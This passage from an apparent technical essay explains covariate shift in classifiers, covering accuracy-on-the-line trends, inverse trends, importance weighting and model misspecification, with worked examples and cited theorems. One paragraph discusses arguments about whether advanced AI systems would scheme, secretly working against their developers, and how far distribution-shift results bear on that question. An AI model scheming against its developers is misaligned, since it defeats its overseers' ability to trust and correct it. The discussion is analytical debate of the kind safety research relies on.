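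Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and a random direction. In d dimensions it is typically around 1/√d, so with thousands of pixels it is close to zero, and the relation is nearly a straight line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy on the source distribution has 75.8% on the shifted one, and a classifier with 97.7% has 91.9%. Theorists have since found an exact linear relation in random feature regression, a simplified model of a neural network.

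This only roughly describes what happens with real images. The label rule usually changes along with the clusters, so the shift is a pure covariate shift only if β = 0 and α = γ². When β is zero, accuracy falls because the clusters overlap more, which lowers the Bayes classifier's accuracy too. Judging by the human results on CIFAR-10.1, greater overlap probably isn't the main cause of the accuracy drop on that dataset.

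The model is more useful for showing how the linear relationship between source and shifted accuracy can fail. Suppose the clusters aren't round, and a classifier can rely on either of two measurements. The first has class means of ±2 and a variance of 1, and the second has class means of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01. Each measurement alone gives 97.7% accuracy. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to both reduces accuracy to 96.3% for a classifier using the first measurement and to 65% for one using the second. No line can predict both results from source accuracy, because the two classifiers have the same source accuracy but differ by 31 points after the shift.

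If the noise had been in proportion to the original variances, 0.25 for the first measurement and 0.0025 for the second, both classifiers would have scored 96.3%. So the linear relationship holds when the shift multiplies the whole covariance (the spread of the inputs in every direction) by one factor, and fails when some directions gain relatively more spread than others. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. When they replaced the independent pixel noise with noise that had the same covariance as the pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

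Independent pixel noise damages fine detail most, and fine detail is where ordinary pictures vary least. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) found that the trend also broke down under other changes to fine or medium detail, such as pixelation. CIFAR-10.1 differs from CIFAR-10 mostly in coarse patterns, which may be one reason accuracies on it follow the trend so closely. The researchers also tested pruned networks, which have had many of their connections removed. With one family of pruning methods, networks with higher source accuracy could even do worse on pictures with fine-grained noise. No property they measured, including source accuracy, consistently explained which networks were robust.

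The derivation also assumes that Δ is independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose Δ to lower the accuracy of particular ones, and the relation can then be far from linear. Extra training data that contains information about the shift can instead lift a model above the line.

### Better on the source, worse on the target

In all their 172 pairs of datasets, Wenzel and colleagues never saw target accuracy fall systematically as source accuracy rose. They concluded that maximising source accuracy is still a good strategy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed falling trends because of the models they chose to compare. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, here the source and the target.)

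Teney and colleagues' main evidence comes from Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed used in training and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. The differences in source accuracy were small, so they also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty for relying on the same features as others in the group. These layers covered a much wider range of source accuracy. Across that range, target accuracy first rose with source accuracy and then fell.

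When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary versions trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together, the falling trends disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical streak, with similar source accuracy but very different target accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported for some datasets. Researchers who keep only the version with the best source accuracy can't find a trade-off, because they have discarded the models needed to see it.

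Wenzel and colleagues accept that trade-offs between source and target accuracy may exist, but suspect they are uncommon in test sets that were not chosen adversarially. Teney and colleagues found inverse trends of varying strength on four of five further datasets, but say it is hard to tell how common the problem is. Their clearest Camelyon17 plots also depend on last layers that they deliberately pushed away from the usual solution. The data do not force the trade-off, since the best methods on Camelyon17 build in extra knowledge of the task and beat all of these classifiers on both source and target. Still, the experiments show that choosing a model by source accuracy alone can miss one that is more accurate on the target. A common cause of the trade-off is a shortcut, such as relying on a background that appears with one class in the source and another in the target.

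Wrong training labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite pictures in which region and label were correlated, then tested them on pictures without that correlation. With clean labels, source and target accuracy rose together. The researchers then corrupted each label with probability 0.5 and trained networks until they fitted every label. In these networks, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose. Networks that did not fit all the noisy labels still showed a rising trend, but a weaker one.

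The reason is that the features that truly determine a label can't account for a wrong one. To fit it, a network has to use irrelevant details of that particular example, and its predictions then depend on details that a shift may change. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier uses k irrelevant inputs with weights between τ and M in size. The shift adds random noise of scale s to each, along with an average push of strength g against the weights. Let C be the highest score the classifier gives to any input that it labels positive, and suppose C is at most τgk. The probability that the shift flips a correct positive prediction is then at least

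1 − exp(−k(τg − C/k)² / (2s²M²)).

With enough irrelevant inputs, almost every such prediction flips. In their simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, because the classifier used more irrelevant inputs to fit the additional wrong labels.

Whether the trend is inverse depends on the direction of the push g. In Miller and colleagues' model the shift has a random direction, which in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the weights and has almost no effect. Sanyal and colleagues assume a shift that works against the weights, and in their simulations the inverse trend turned into a rising one as the angle between the shift and the weights approached 90 degrees. On their two image datasets, they report that noisy labels produced the inverse trend only when the source also contained a shortcut. A noise probability of 0.5 is also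 very high. These results are a good reason not to fit every label in a noisy dataset, but they don't show that ordinary labelling mistakes reverse the trend.

### Averages that hide a failing group

Average accuracy on the target inputs can rise even as accuracy on some of them falls. Suppose that on 90% of target inputs, accuracy rises from 80% with an older model to 90% with a newer one, while on the other 10% it falls from 60% to 40%. Average accuracy rises from 78% to 85%, so a plot of averages would not show the decline.

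Mania and Sra's conditions permit this. In the example, the older model needs to be right and the newer one wrong on only 2% of all inputs, well within the 5% they found for most pairs of ImageNet classifiers. Teney and colleagues point to a real case, a subset of CIFAR pictures identified by Kaplun and colleagues, on which classifiers do worse as their accuracy on ordinary test pictures rises. The remedy is to measure accuracy separately for the groups that matter. Miller and colleagues did this with the satellite pictures by scoring each model on its worst region. The line held there too, so averaging can't explain every line.

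The choice of benchmarks may also make the rising trend look more universal than it is. By Mania and Sra's argument, the accuracies of similar classifiers must fall close to a line when a shift is mild, and only a large shift can move them off it. A benchmark with a nearly perfect line may therefore contain no shift that could expose a classifier's reliance on a bad shortcut.

### What a line leaves open

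Users can rank models with a line, but all of the models may still lose a great deal of accuracy. If every model lost exactly 40 points, the plot would show a perfect straight line. Even if users know that a line exists, they need labelled target data for at least a few models to fit its slope and height.

The line also doesn't show where the loss in accuracy comes from. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 and its newer versions, without training them on CIFAR-10 pictures. Nothing in their training favoured the old test set over the new ones. Their accuracy still fell on the new pictures, but by less than that of models trained on CIFAR-10. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the source data, and part from the new pictures being harder for current networks to classify.

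These limits matter when people use the correlation to argue about much larger changes. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) cite it against the argument that advanced AI systems are likely to scheme, or secretly work against their developers, because more possible goals would lead them to scheme than not. They reply that similar counting would imply that networks fail on new data, because most functions that fit the training data do badly elsewhere. In practice networks usually learn patterns that carry over, and they cite Miller and colleagues' results as evidence that this happens even when the test data look fairly different.

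This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines training as a random draw from all the functions that fit the data. But the correlation holds for the kinds of shift that researchers have tested, and a deployed AI system may encounter a different kind. Testing many shifts helps only if the new one resembles them. The Camelyon17 models had 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, but some did no better than chance on slides from a new hospital.

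## Models rich enough to contain the true rule

Networks may stay accurate under covariate shift because of their capacity. A large network can represent so many functions that the true label rule is probably among them. If it is, and the source covers the target's inputs, terms 2 and 3 of the earlier split are zero. The remaining error is the Bayes error plus term 4, the extra error from learning on a limited number of source examples. The capacity explanation therefore depends on how much a shift increases term 4.

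### Why the true rule stays best

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This is the same as minimising the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed label. Most neural classifiers train on this loss.

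Let p*(y|x) be the true label rule and p(y|x) a model's version of it. At a single input x, the model's expected loss exceeds that of the true rule by

Σ p*(y|x) · log[p*(y|x) / p(y|x)],

where the sum runs over the labels. This is the KL divergence between the two sets of label probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model has the probabilities exactly right, so the true rule stays best however a shift changes the mix of inputs.

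In the smoking example, suppose a model estimates the risk for heavy smokers at 20% instead of 10% and is correct for everyone else. The formula gives 0.037 for heavy smokers and zero for the rest. The model's excess risk is then 0.0037 in the source, where 10% of people smoke heavily, and 0.011 in the target, where 30% do. Its accuracy is unaffected, because it still predicts "no cancer" for everybody. In general, an excess risk of R in log loss allows at most √(2R) extra classification errors per input. This limit can be very loose. In the target it is 15%, although the model makes no extra errors.

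Shimodaira showed that when the model is well-specified, plain maximum likelihood is the most efficient of the weighted likelihood methods in the limit of infinitely many examples. His result left open how well maximum likelihood does with limited data, and whether an algorithm outside that family could beat it.

### What a shift costs in examples

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answered both questions for models with a fixed number of parameters, d. They assume n labelled source examples and no target labels. Once n is large enough, the excess risk of plain maximum likelihood on the target is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at most

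c · Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n,

where c is a constant, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information under the source and the target. Tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Fisher information is a matrix that records how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values in each direction. In directions where the loss rises steeply on the source, the examples determine the parameters precisely. Where it is nearly flat, quite wrong values fit almost as well as the true ones. On the target, the steepness measures how much a given parameter error raises the loss there.

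If e is the error in the fitted parameters, the excess target loss is roughly ½ eᵀ I_T e. After fitting on n source examples, the covariance of e is roughly I_S⁻¹/n, so the expected excess loss is about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n). Without a shift, I_T and I_S are equal and the trace is d, the number of parameters.

For example, suppose a linear regression has ten independent inputs with mean zero and variance 1 in the source, and the label is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance 1. The Fisher information is then the covariance matrix of the inputs, and the trace is the sum of the ratios of target variance to source variance. The table shows roughly how many source examples it takes to reduce the average squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, to 0.01.

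| Target inputs | Trace | Source examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 10 | 1,000 |
| One input has 100 times the variance | 109 | 10,900 |
| One input has 1,000 times the variance | 1,009 | 100,900 |

With 100 times the variance, typical values of that input are ten times as large, so an error in its weight changes the prediction by ten times as much and adds a hundred times as much to the squared error. The other nine inputs contribute as before, so the model needs 10.9 times as many examples, and in the last row 100.9 times as many. If all ten variances fell by half instead, the trace would be 5 and the model would need fewer examples for the target than for the source. Ge and colleagues work out the case where the mean moves by a distance a while the variances stay at 1. The trace is then a² + d, so a move of three units in ten dimensions raises it only from 10 to 19.

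In the last two rows of the table, the density ratio is unbounded because inputs far from the centre are vastly more probable under the target than under the source. Many earlier theorems assumed a bounded ratio, so they don't apply here. Ge and colleagues don't need a bound, because a linear rule learned near the centre also holds far away from it. Their result therefore depends heavily on the true rule being linear or, more generally, belonging to the model class. The source inputs must still vary at least a little in every direction, since the trace is infinite if one variance is zero.

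The same calculation offers another partial explanation for the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. In the second row, excess squared error is about 10/n on the source and 109/n on the target, so adding data lowers both while their ratio stays the same. But Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy, and their lines ran through many different model classes, which this argument doesn't cover.

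### Nothing does much better

Ge and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm that learns from n source examples, even one with exact knowledge of both input distributions, there are true parameters within a given neighbourhood for which the expected excess risk is at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n), once n is large enough. Plain maximum likelihood is therefore "minimax optimal", meaning that no algorithm has a worst case that is better by more than a constant factor, ignoring the logarithm. The bound holds for the particular source and target distributions, whereas such bounds often hold only for the least favourable pair in some large family.

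The bound covers importance weighting. Ge and colleagues show that in a well-specified model, weighting replaces the trace with a quantity that is never smaller. For a single input whose variance rises from 1 to 1.5, their formulas give 1.5 for plain fitting and 2.3 for weighted fitting, so weighting needs about 54% more examples. If the variance doubles, the weighted figure is already infinite, because a few distant examples receive enormous weights.

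The ranking can reverse when the model is misspecified. Ge and colleagues show that plain maximum likelihood can then converge to the wrong parameters, while the weighted version converges to the best fit for the target. But their guarantee for weighting requires a bounded density ratio, and they prove weighting optimal only for a constructed example.

The well-specified theorem requires the loss to have bounded third derivatives, the Fisher information on the source to be invertible, and the loss on the training data to have a single minimum. The bound also applies only when there are enough examples. For linear regression with d inputs, the required number grows in proportion to d when the shift is small and to d³ when it is large. For logistic regression, where the mean moves by a distance r, it grows as d⁴(1 + r⁶). With ten inputs and r = 1, that is 20,000 examples before constants and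 logarithmic factors, though Ge and colleagues concede that the threshold may be higher than necessary.

The requirement of a single minimum can be relaxed in one case, phase retrieval, where the label is the square of a weighted sum plus noise. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, so there are always at least two minima, and it doesn't matter which of the two the algorithm finds.

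### When the rule has no known form

All of this assumes that the true rule belongs to a known family with d parameters. Nonparametric theory assumes less, usually only that the label probabilities change smoothly with the input. An algorithm can then learn about an input only from examples fairly close to it, so its accuracy on the target depends on how many source examples lie near typical target inputs.

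Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this with a transfer exponent, γ. It is the smallest number for which some constant C above zero satisfies

source probability of B(x, r) ≥ C · (r/Δ)^γ · target probability of B(x, r)

for practically every target input x and every radius r. B(x, r) is the set of inputs within distance r of x, and Δ is the largest distance between any two inputs. If γ is zero, the source covers every neighbourhood of a target input at least in proportion to the target. If γ is 2, the source's share of a neighbourhood can shrink relative to the target's as the square of its radius.

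A bounded density ratio gives γ = 0. If the target is uniform between −1 and 1 and the source density is proportional to |x|², source examples become scarce near zero and γ is 2. The exponent also covers cases where the density ratio doesn't exist. If the source fills a cube and the target lies on a flat sheet through it, γ is 1, the difference in their dimensions. If the source and target are swapped, γ is infinite because most of the cube has no source examples nearby. γ can be infinite even when both distributions can produce the same inputs, if the source density falls towards zero fast enough.

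Two further quantities determine the error: how smooth the label rule is, and how rarely the target produces inputs with label probabilities near 50%. Suppose the label probability changes at most in proportion to distance, and the share of target inputs with a probability within t of 50% is at most proportional to t. For target inputs spread fairly evenly over two dimensions, Kpotufe and Martinet's bound on excess classification error is then of order

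n^(−2/(4 + γ)).

Cutting this error to a tenth takes 100 times as many source examples if γ is 0, 1,000 times as many if γ is 2, and 10,000 times as many if γ is 4. A larger γ also makes source labels less useful relative to target labels. Up to constant factors, a million source labels are as useful as a million target labels if γ is 0, but only as useful as 10,000 if γ is 2 and 1,000 if γ is 4.

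A nearest-neighbour classifier achieves these rates, and Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no method has a better worst case, even when given both input distributions. Additional unlabelled inputs therefore can't improve the rate. The rates are also very slow when the inputs have many dimensions. If the target inputs filled 100 dimensions and γ were zero, cutting the error to a tenth would take about 10⁵¹ times as many examples. Networks learn to classify pictures with far less data than that, so their success must depend on more than smoothness.

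### A class that contains the truth and still fits badly

In *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) found that plain fitting can go wrong even when the model class contains the true function. They studied kernel methods, which build a function by adding up similarities between a new input and the training inputs. Kernel ridge regression minimises the average squared error plus λ times the function's squared norm. Rougher functions have larger norms, so a larger λ gives a smoother fit.

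Suppose the density ratio never exceeds B. For one standard family of kernels, Ma and colleagues show that unweighted ridge regression has a target error of order (B/n)^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, a density ratio of up to 10 thus raises the error about as much as removing nine tenths of the examples. No other method can improve on this worst-case error by more than logarithmic factors. Setting λ requires knowing only the upper limit B, not the density ratio itself.

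The best λ becomes smaller as B grows, so in this setting a larger shift calls for a weaker penalty, although a practitioner might expect the opposite. The penalty pulls the fitted function away from the true one, and there are few examples to counteract this pull in regions that the source rarely reaches. The target may have many inputs in those regions.

Instead of penalizing the norm, one can cap it and choose the function with the smallest training error. If the cap equals the norm of the true function, the class contains that function and nothing rougher. Without a shift, this method is then as good as ridge regression. With a shift, Ma and colleagues construct cases in which its error is at least of order B³/n². If B grows as n^(2/3), this lower bound stops shrinking, while the error of ridge regression still falls as n^(−2/9), up to logarithmic factors. The two methods differ because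 the function that fits the source best can be far from the best one for the target, a problem that also affects misspecified models. In simulations with 8,000 to 128,000 examples, the norms of the ridge estimates grew with B, and a fixed cap excludes such functions.

This does not contradict "maximum likelihood is all you need", even though least squares is maximum likelihood when the noise is Gaussian, because Ge and colleagues assume a fixed number of parameters and enough examples to determine all of them. A kernel class can have infinitely many independent directions, and no finite dataset determines them all. Ma and colleagues also treat shifts whose density ratio has no upper limit but has a finite average square. For those shifts, they recommend weighting the examples and capping the largest weights.

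### Theorems about deep networks

Theorists have recently extended these results to deep networks. *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (Kengne and Mossa Ockegna, 2026) studies networks trained with a penalty on the number of nonzero weights. If the density ratio is bounded, these networks attain the best possible convergence rate, up to logarithmic factors, with or without importance weighting. If the ratio is unbounded but all its moments are finite, the weighted networks still attain that rate, but there is no such guarantee for the unweighted ones. *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses one network to estimate the density ratio and another to estimate the regression function.

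Kengne and Mossa Ockegna's rate still worsens quickly with the number of inputs. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift*, avoid this by assuming that the true function is built in layers, from smooth functions that each take only K inputs. The target error of their weighted network is then of order

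N^(−2p/(2p + K)), up to logarithms,

where p measures smoothness and N is an effective sample size. If p and K are both 2, the error falls as N^(−2/3) even with 100 inputs. Without the layered structure, K would be 100 and the error would fall only as N^(−1/26).

N is a sum over the source datasets. Each contributes its number of examples divided by its noise variance and by 1 + s, where s measures how far its inputs differ from the target's. If two sources each have 10,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, and s is 0 for the first and 9 for the second, then N is 10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. The shifted examples still help, but each counts a tenth as much. Xu and colleagues prove that no method has a better worst-case rate, except by logarithmic factors.

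These theorems help explain why a deep network could do better than a nearest-neighbour method, but the networks in them differ from the ones people use. Xu and colleagues prescribe a network whose size grows much more slowly than the data. With a million effective examples, p = K = 2 and all unspecified constants set to 1, their formulas give about 650 nonzero weights, whereas practical networks often have more weights than training examples. Their theorem also concerns the network with the smallest possible weighted training loss, and they don't show that gradient descent would find it.

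### From "approximately" to a real network

Ge and colleagues argue that their theorem matters in practice because large models are expressive enough to make the setting "approximately" well-specified. This is plausible, but they don't test it. A direct test would train one network on labelled examples from both source and target. If it did about as well on each distribution as a network trained on that distribution alone, a single classifier would suffice for both, and limited capacity could explain little of the accuracy lost under shift. A network's ability to fit all its training labels is weaker evidence, because it shows only that some function in the model class agrees with those labels on those inputs.

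Training may not find a good classifier for the target even when the model class contains one. In Khorasani and colleagues' experiment, networks trained on noisy pictures did far worse on clean pictures than networks of the same kind trained on clean pictures.

Capacity can even make the true rule harder to find. In the ten-input regression with only five examples and no noise, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, including the true ones. A common procedure chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. On average, this recovers only half of the squared length of the true weight vector. The model is well-specified, but Ge and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply because the training loss has no unique minimum.

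Overparameterized networks are in the same position. Some of their many minima are harmless, as in phase retrieval. For instance, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the predictions. Other minima give the same predictions on the training examples but different ones elsewhere. Teney and colleagues' ten tumour-tissue networks had identical capacity, so capacity can't explain why some of them did so much better than others on slides from a new hospital.

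A model class that contains a close approximation to the true rule, but not the rule itself, can still give poor predictions after a large shift. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* examines classes in which some function is close to the truth on every input. Suppose that function is never off by more than 0.1, so its squared error is at most 0.01 under any input distribution. Plain fitting on unlimited source data will find a function whose average squared error on the source is also at most 0.01, but it may be a different function. It could be almost perfect on 99% of source inputs and have a squared error of 1 on the remaining 1%. If the target consists entirely of inputs from that 1%, the density ratio there is 100, and the target error is 1, which is 100 times the 0.01 bound. The paper proves that plain fitting cannot avoid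 this kind of amplification in the worst case.

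## When the shift moves the best classifier a model can reach

Even with unlimited data and perfect training, a limited model must make some mistakes, and training puts them where source inputs are rare. If those inputs are common in the target, a different model from the same class may do better on the target. This loss is term 3 of the earlier split.

### One threshold for four regions

Suppose inputs lie along a line in four consecutive regions, A, B, C and D. Inputs in A and C are always negative, and inputs in B and D are always positive. The model can only choose a threshold, above which it predicts "positive". In the source distribution, A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. In the target distribution, A and D keep these probabilities, but C has probability m and B has probability 0.4 − m.

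A threshold inside a region is never better than both ends of that region, so only five positions matter.

| Threshold | Regions it gets wrong | Source error | Target error | Target error if m = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below A | A and C | 0.5 | 0.4 + m | 0.7 |
| Between A and B | C | 0.1 | m | 0.3 |
| Between B and C | B and C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Between C and D | B | 0.3 | 0.4 − m | 0.1 |
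| Above D | B and D | 0.5 | 0.6 − m | 0.3 |

On the source, the best threshold lies between A and B and has 90% accuracy. It is also the best threshold on the target when m is at most 0.2. Above 0.2, the threshold between C and D is better, and the old threshold's accuracy is lower by m − (0.4 − m) = 2m − 0.4. At m = 0.3, the old threshold has 70% accuracy and the new one has 90%. The Bayes error is zero, so the old threshold's 30% error consists of 10 points from term 2 and 20 points from term 3.

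Accuracy can drop even when the best classifier the model can reach stays the same. As m rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the old threshold's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, but no other threshold would do better. Retraining this model on labelled target data would not improve its accuracy in that range, but at m = 0.3 it would recover 20 points.

Importance weighting recovers the new threshold without target labels. At m = 0.3, the density ratio is 1/3 in B, 3 in C and 1 elsewhere. The old threshold has a weighted source error of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the new one has 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1, so minimising the weighted error selects the new threshold.

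Extra capacity helps only if it removes the mistakes that the shift makes common. A model with three thresholds can label all four regions correctly, so its accuracy is 100% for every m and it doesn't need the weights. A model with two thresholds would do no better than a model with one, because the correct labels change sign three times along the line and it must still get some region wrong. Mislabeling C loses the least accuracy on the source, but once m exceeds 0.2, mislabeling B loses the least on the target.

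### Three conditions for a sharp drop

For a shift to make a previously good classifier fall far behind another in its class, three things must hold:

1. The source's ideal classifier makes mistakes on some inputs that the Bayes classifier would get right.
2. The target produces those inputs often.
3. Another classifier in the class does better on them, and doesn't lose as much on the target's other inputs.

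The first condition fails when the model class is well specified and the source distribution covers the target. If only the third condition fails, accuracy can still drop, as it does when m rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The remedy in that case is a richer model.

The first two conditions also put a limit on the damage. Let e(x) be how much more often the source's ideal classifier errs at input x than the Bayes classifier does. If no input is more than W times as probable under the target as under the source, then

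terms 2 and 3 on the target = Σ q(x) e(x) ≤ W · Σ p(x) e(x).

The last sum is the avoidable error of the source's ideal classifier on the source. In the four-region example it is 0.1 and W is 3, so the limit is 0.3, which the old threshold reaches. If the avoidable error were half a percentage point and W were 4, terms 2 and 3 together could not exceed two percentage points. These terms therefore stay small under moderate shifts when the class nearly contains the label rule. For images, though, W may be enormous, which makes the limit too loose to be of much use.

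### The closest function depends on the inputs

Ge and colleagues showed that plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters when a model with a fixed number of parameters is misspecified. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) extend this to much richer models in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* They study kernel ridge regression, the penalised method that Ma and colleagues analysed for well-specified classes.

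Their result concerns projections. The projection of the true function onto a model class is the member of the class with the smallest average squared distance from it. The average runs over inputs, so the projection can differ between source and target. Call the two projections f_S and f_T. For the function f̂ that unweighted training produces from n source examples, they prove a bound of the form

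distance(f̂, f_T) ≤ (a term that shrinks as n grows) + distance(f_S, f_T),

where both distances are root-mean-square differences over the target inputs. More data removes the first term but not the second, because unweighted training converges to f_S. With the right importance weights, it converges to f_T instead.

Suppose a model that can fit only straight lines has to learn a function that squares its input. The inputs are 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 in the source and 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 in the target. The best line for either distribution has an average squared error of 0.19 on that distribution. The best line for the source has an error of 0.49 on the target, however many source examples there are. A model that could fit parabolas would have no error on either distribution.

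With squared error, the best line usually moves a little with every change in the input distribution, whereas the threshold in the earlier example stays fixed at first and then jumps. The projection can move without reducing accuracy, because a classifier that answers "positive" whenever its fitted function is above zero can give the same answers after the function changes. Gogolashvili and colleagues cover classification only where the model class contains the true function.

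If the class contains the true function, the two projections are the same, so weighting isn't needed and, as with maximum likelihood, can make the fit noisier. If the class is misspecified, the user has to weigh this extra noise against the error from fitting f_S instead of f_T, which more data won't remove. Capping the largest weights is one compromise. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that if the cap rises suitably with n, the fit still converges to f_T, and almost as fast as it would without a shift.

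Their simulations use one input. It follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.5 in the source, and mean 1.5 and variance 0.3 in the target. The true function is exp(−1/x^(2k)), which is near 0 around the origin and rises towards 1 on both sides. When k is 1, the rise is gentle, and unweighted training with a Gaussian kernel does slightly better than weighted training. When k is 25, the function is almost a step, and weighting helps.

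A Gaussian kernel can't generate the step exactly, but it can generate functions that come arbitrarily close to it on average. With unlimited data and a penalty that shrinks to zero, weighting should therefore make no difference. Weighting helped here because the data were limited and the penalty favoured smooth functions, so the fit could not follow the step closely everywhere, just as if the class of functions itself were limited.

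Gogolashvili and colleagues also tried polynomial kernels of degrees 1 to 7 on the gentle curve. Weighting clearly helped at degree 1, where the model is a straight line. The curve and the source inputs are both symmetric around zero, so without a penalty, the best line for the source is horizontal, at a height of about 0.14, while the curve's height at 1.5 is 0.64.

*Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) includes a similar comparison. With a polynomial class of degree 3, which contained the true function, unweighted fits were as good as weighted ones under covariate shift. Under label shift, leaving out the weights raised the error considerably even with that class, because label shift changes the rule relating inputs to labels and more capacity can't make up for that.

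### When a wrong model is good enough

Few models of real data contain the exact label rule, so it would be useful to know when a misspecified model is safe anyway. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, distinguish three cases, each with a straight line as the model:

- The true function is a cubic curve that no line fits over the whole range, although some line fits the middle well. If the target concentrates there, weighting can help a great deal.
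- The true function is slightly curved, and some line is close to it at every input. That line is good for every target.
- The true function is straight except at a single input, such as a cancer patient whose tumour vanished on its own. This matters only if the target has many such patients.

Wen and colleagues treat the question as a game in which a learner picks a model and an adversary then reweights the inputs to make the model's loss as large as possible. The adversary may use only reweightings that represent shifts a user considers possible, such as changes in patients' ages. A model is a "dominant strategy" if no other member of its class has a lower loss under any of these reweightings. If there is one, ordinary training on enough data finds such a model, and weighting isn't needed. In the four-region example, the threshold between A and B is a dominant strategy as long as m can't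 exceed 0.2, even though the model is misspecified.

To test for a dominant strategy, Wen and colleagues train one model in the ordinary way and another to minimise the worst-case loss, then let the adversary attack both. If the worst-case losses differ, there is no dominant strategy, but equal losses don't guarantee that there is one. Suppose m can be anything from 0 to 0.3. The old threshold has a worst-case error of 0.3, and every other threshold has a worst-case error of at least 0.4, so both methods choose the old threshold and the test shows no difference. But at m = 0.3, the threshold between C and D is 20 points better than the old one. Wen and colleagues consider such cases contrived and did not encounter any in their experiments, which used convex losses instead of counting errors.

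They applied the test to ten real datasets. With linear models, the two worst-case losses differed significantly on only two datasets, one about liver disorders and one about the fuel consumption of cars. With Gaussian-kernel models, the losses did not differ significantly on any dataset. Weighting reduced the linear models' target loss on the same two datasets. On datasets where the linear model already did well, weighting did not significantly reduce the loss and sometimes raised it.

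This is good evidence that a richer model can replace weighting, but the result for each dataset depends on how much freedom the adversary has. Wen and colleagues chose a medium level, and say that every dataset would fail against a strong enough adversary. The car data contained a natural shift between cities, but they created the shift in the liver test set by favouring inputs on which even a robust linear model did badly.

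The slightly curved case can also fail under shift. A line that is close to the truth everywhere works well on every target, but ordinary training may not produce it. In the previous section's example, training could result in a function that was nearly perfect on 99% of source inputs and off by 1 on the rest, instead of one that was off by 0.1 everywhere.

*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* proposes disagreement-based regression, which needs no information about the target. It compares two functions only on inputs where their predictions differ by more than a set limit, which should be at least three times the error of the function that is close everywhere. With a limit of 0.3, the 99% of inputs where the two functions differ by about 0.1 no longer count. On the remaining 1%, the function that is close everywhere has much lower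 error. The method picks the function that does best in its worst comparison. With enough data, its target error is on the order of 0.01 and no longer grows with the density ratio. But the method only works if some function in the class is nearly right everywhere, so it doesn't help with the threshold model, where every threshold is completely wrong in some region.

### Simple models on synthetic data

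Synthetic data allows the cleanest tests of these ideas, because researchers know both the label rule and the shift. In *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, Bayram and Ahmed (2023) trained five standard classifiers on 20,000 points from a normal distribution, then moved, stretched or rotated that distribution. In the hardest of their twelve two-dimensional experiments, the accuracy of logistic regression, a linear classifier, fell from 82% to 53%, while that of random forests, which average many decision trees, fell only from 99.6% to 97.5%.

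Bayram and Ahmed blame overfitting for logistic regression's loss of accuracy under shift. Misspecification seems more likely, since a model with three parameters can hardly overfit 20,000 examples. Logistic regression also reached only 82% accuracy on familiar inputs, where random forests were almost perfect, which shows that it could not represent the boundary. But Bayram and Ahmed didn't fit logistic regression to the shifted inputs, so we don't know how much better another linear classifier would have done there. Random forests were also much less robust with four inputs than with two, so a flexible model doesn't guarantee robustness when examples are sparse.

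### Small and compressed networks

No one knows the label rule for photographs, so it is hard to tell which networks are misspecified. The most likely are very small networks, compressed networks, strongly regularized networks, and linear classifiers trained on features learned by another network.

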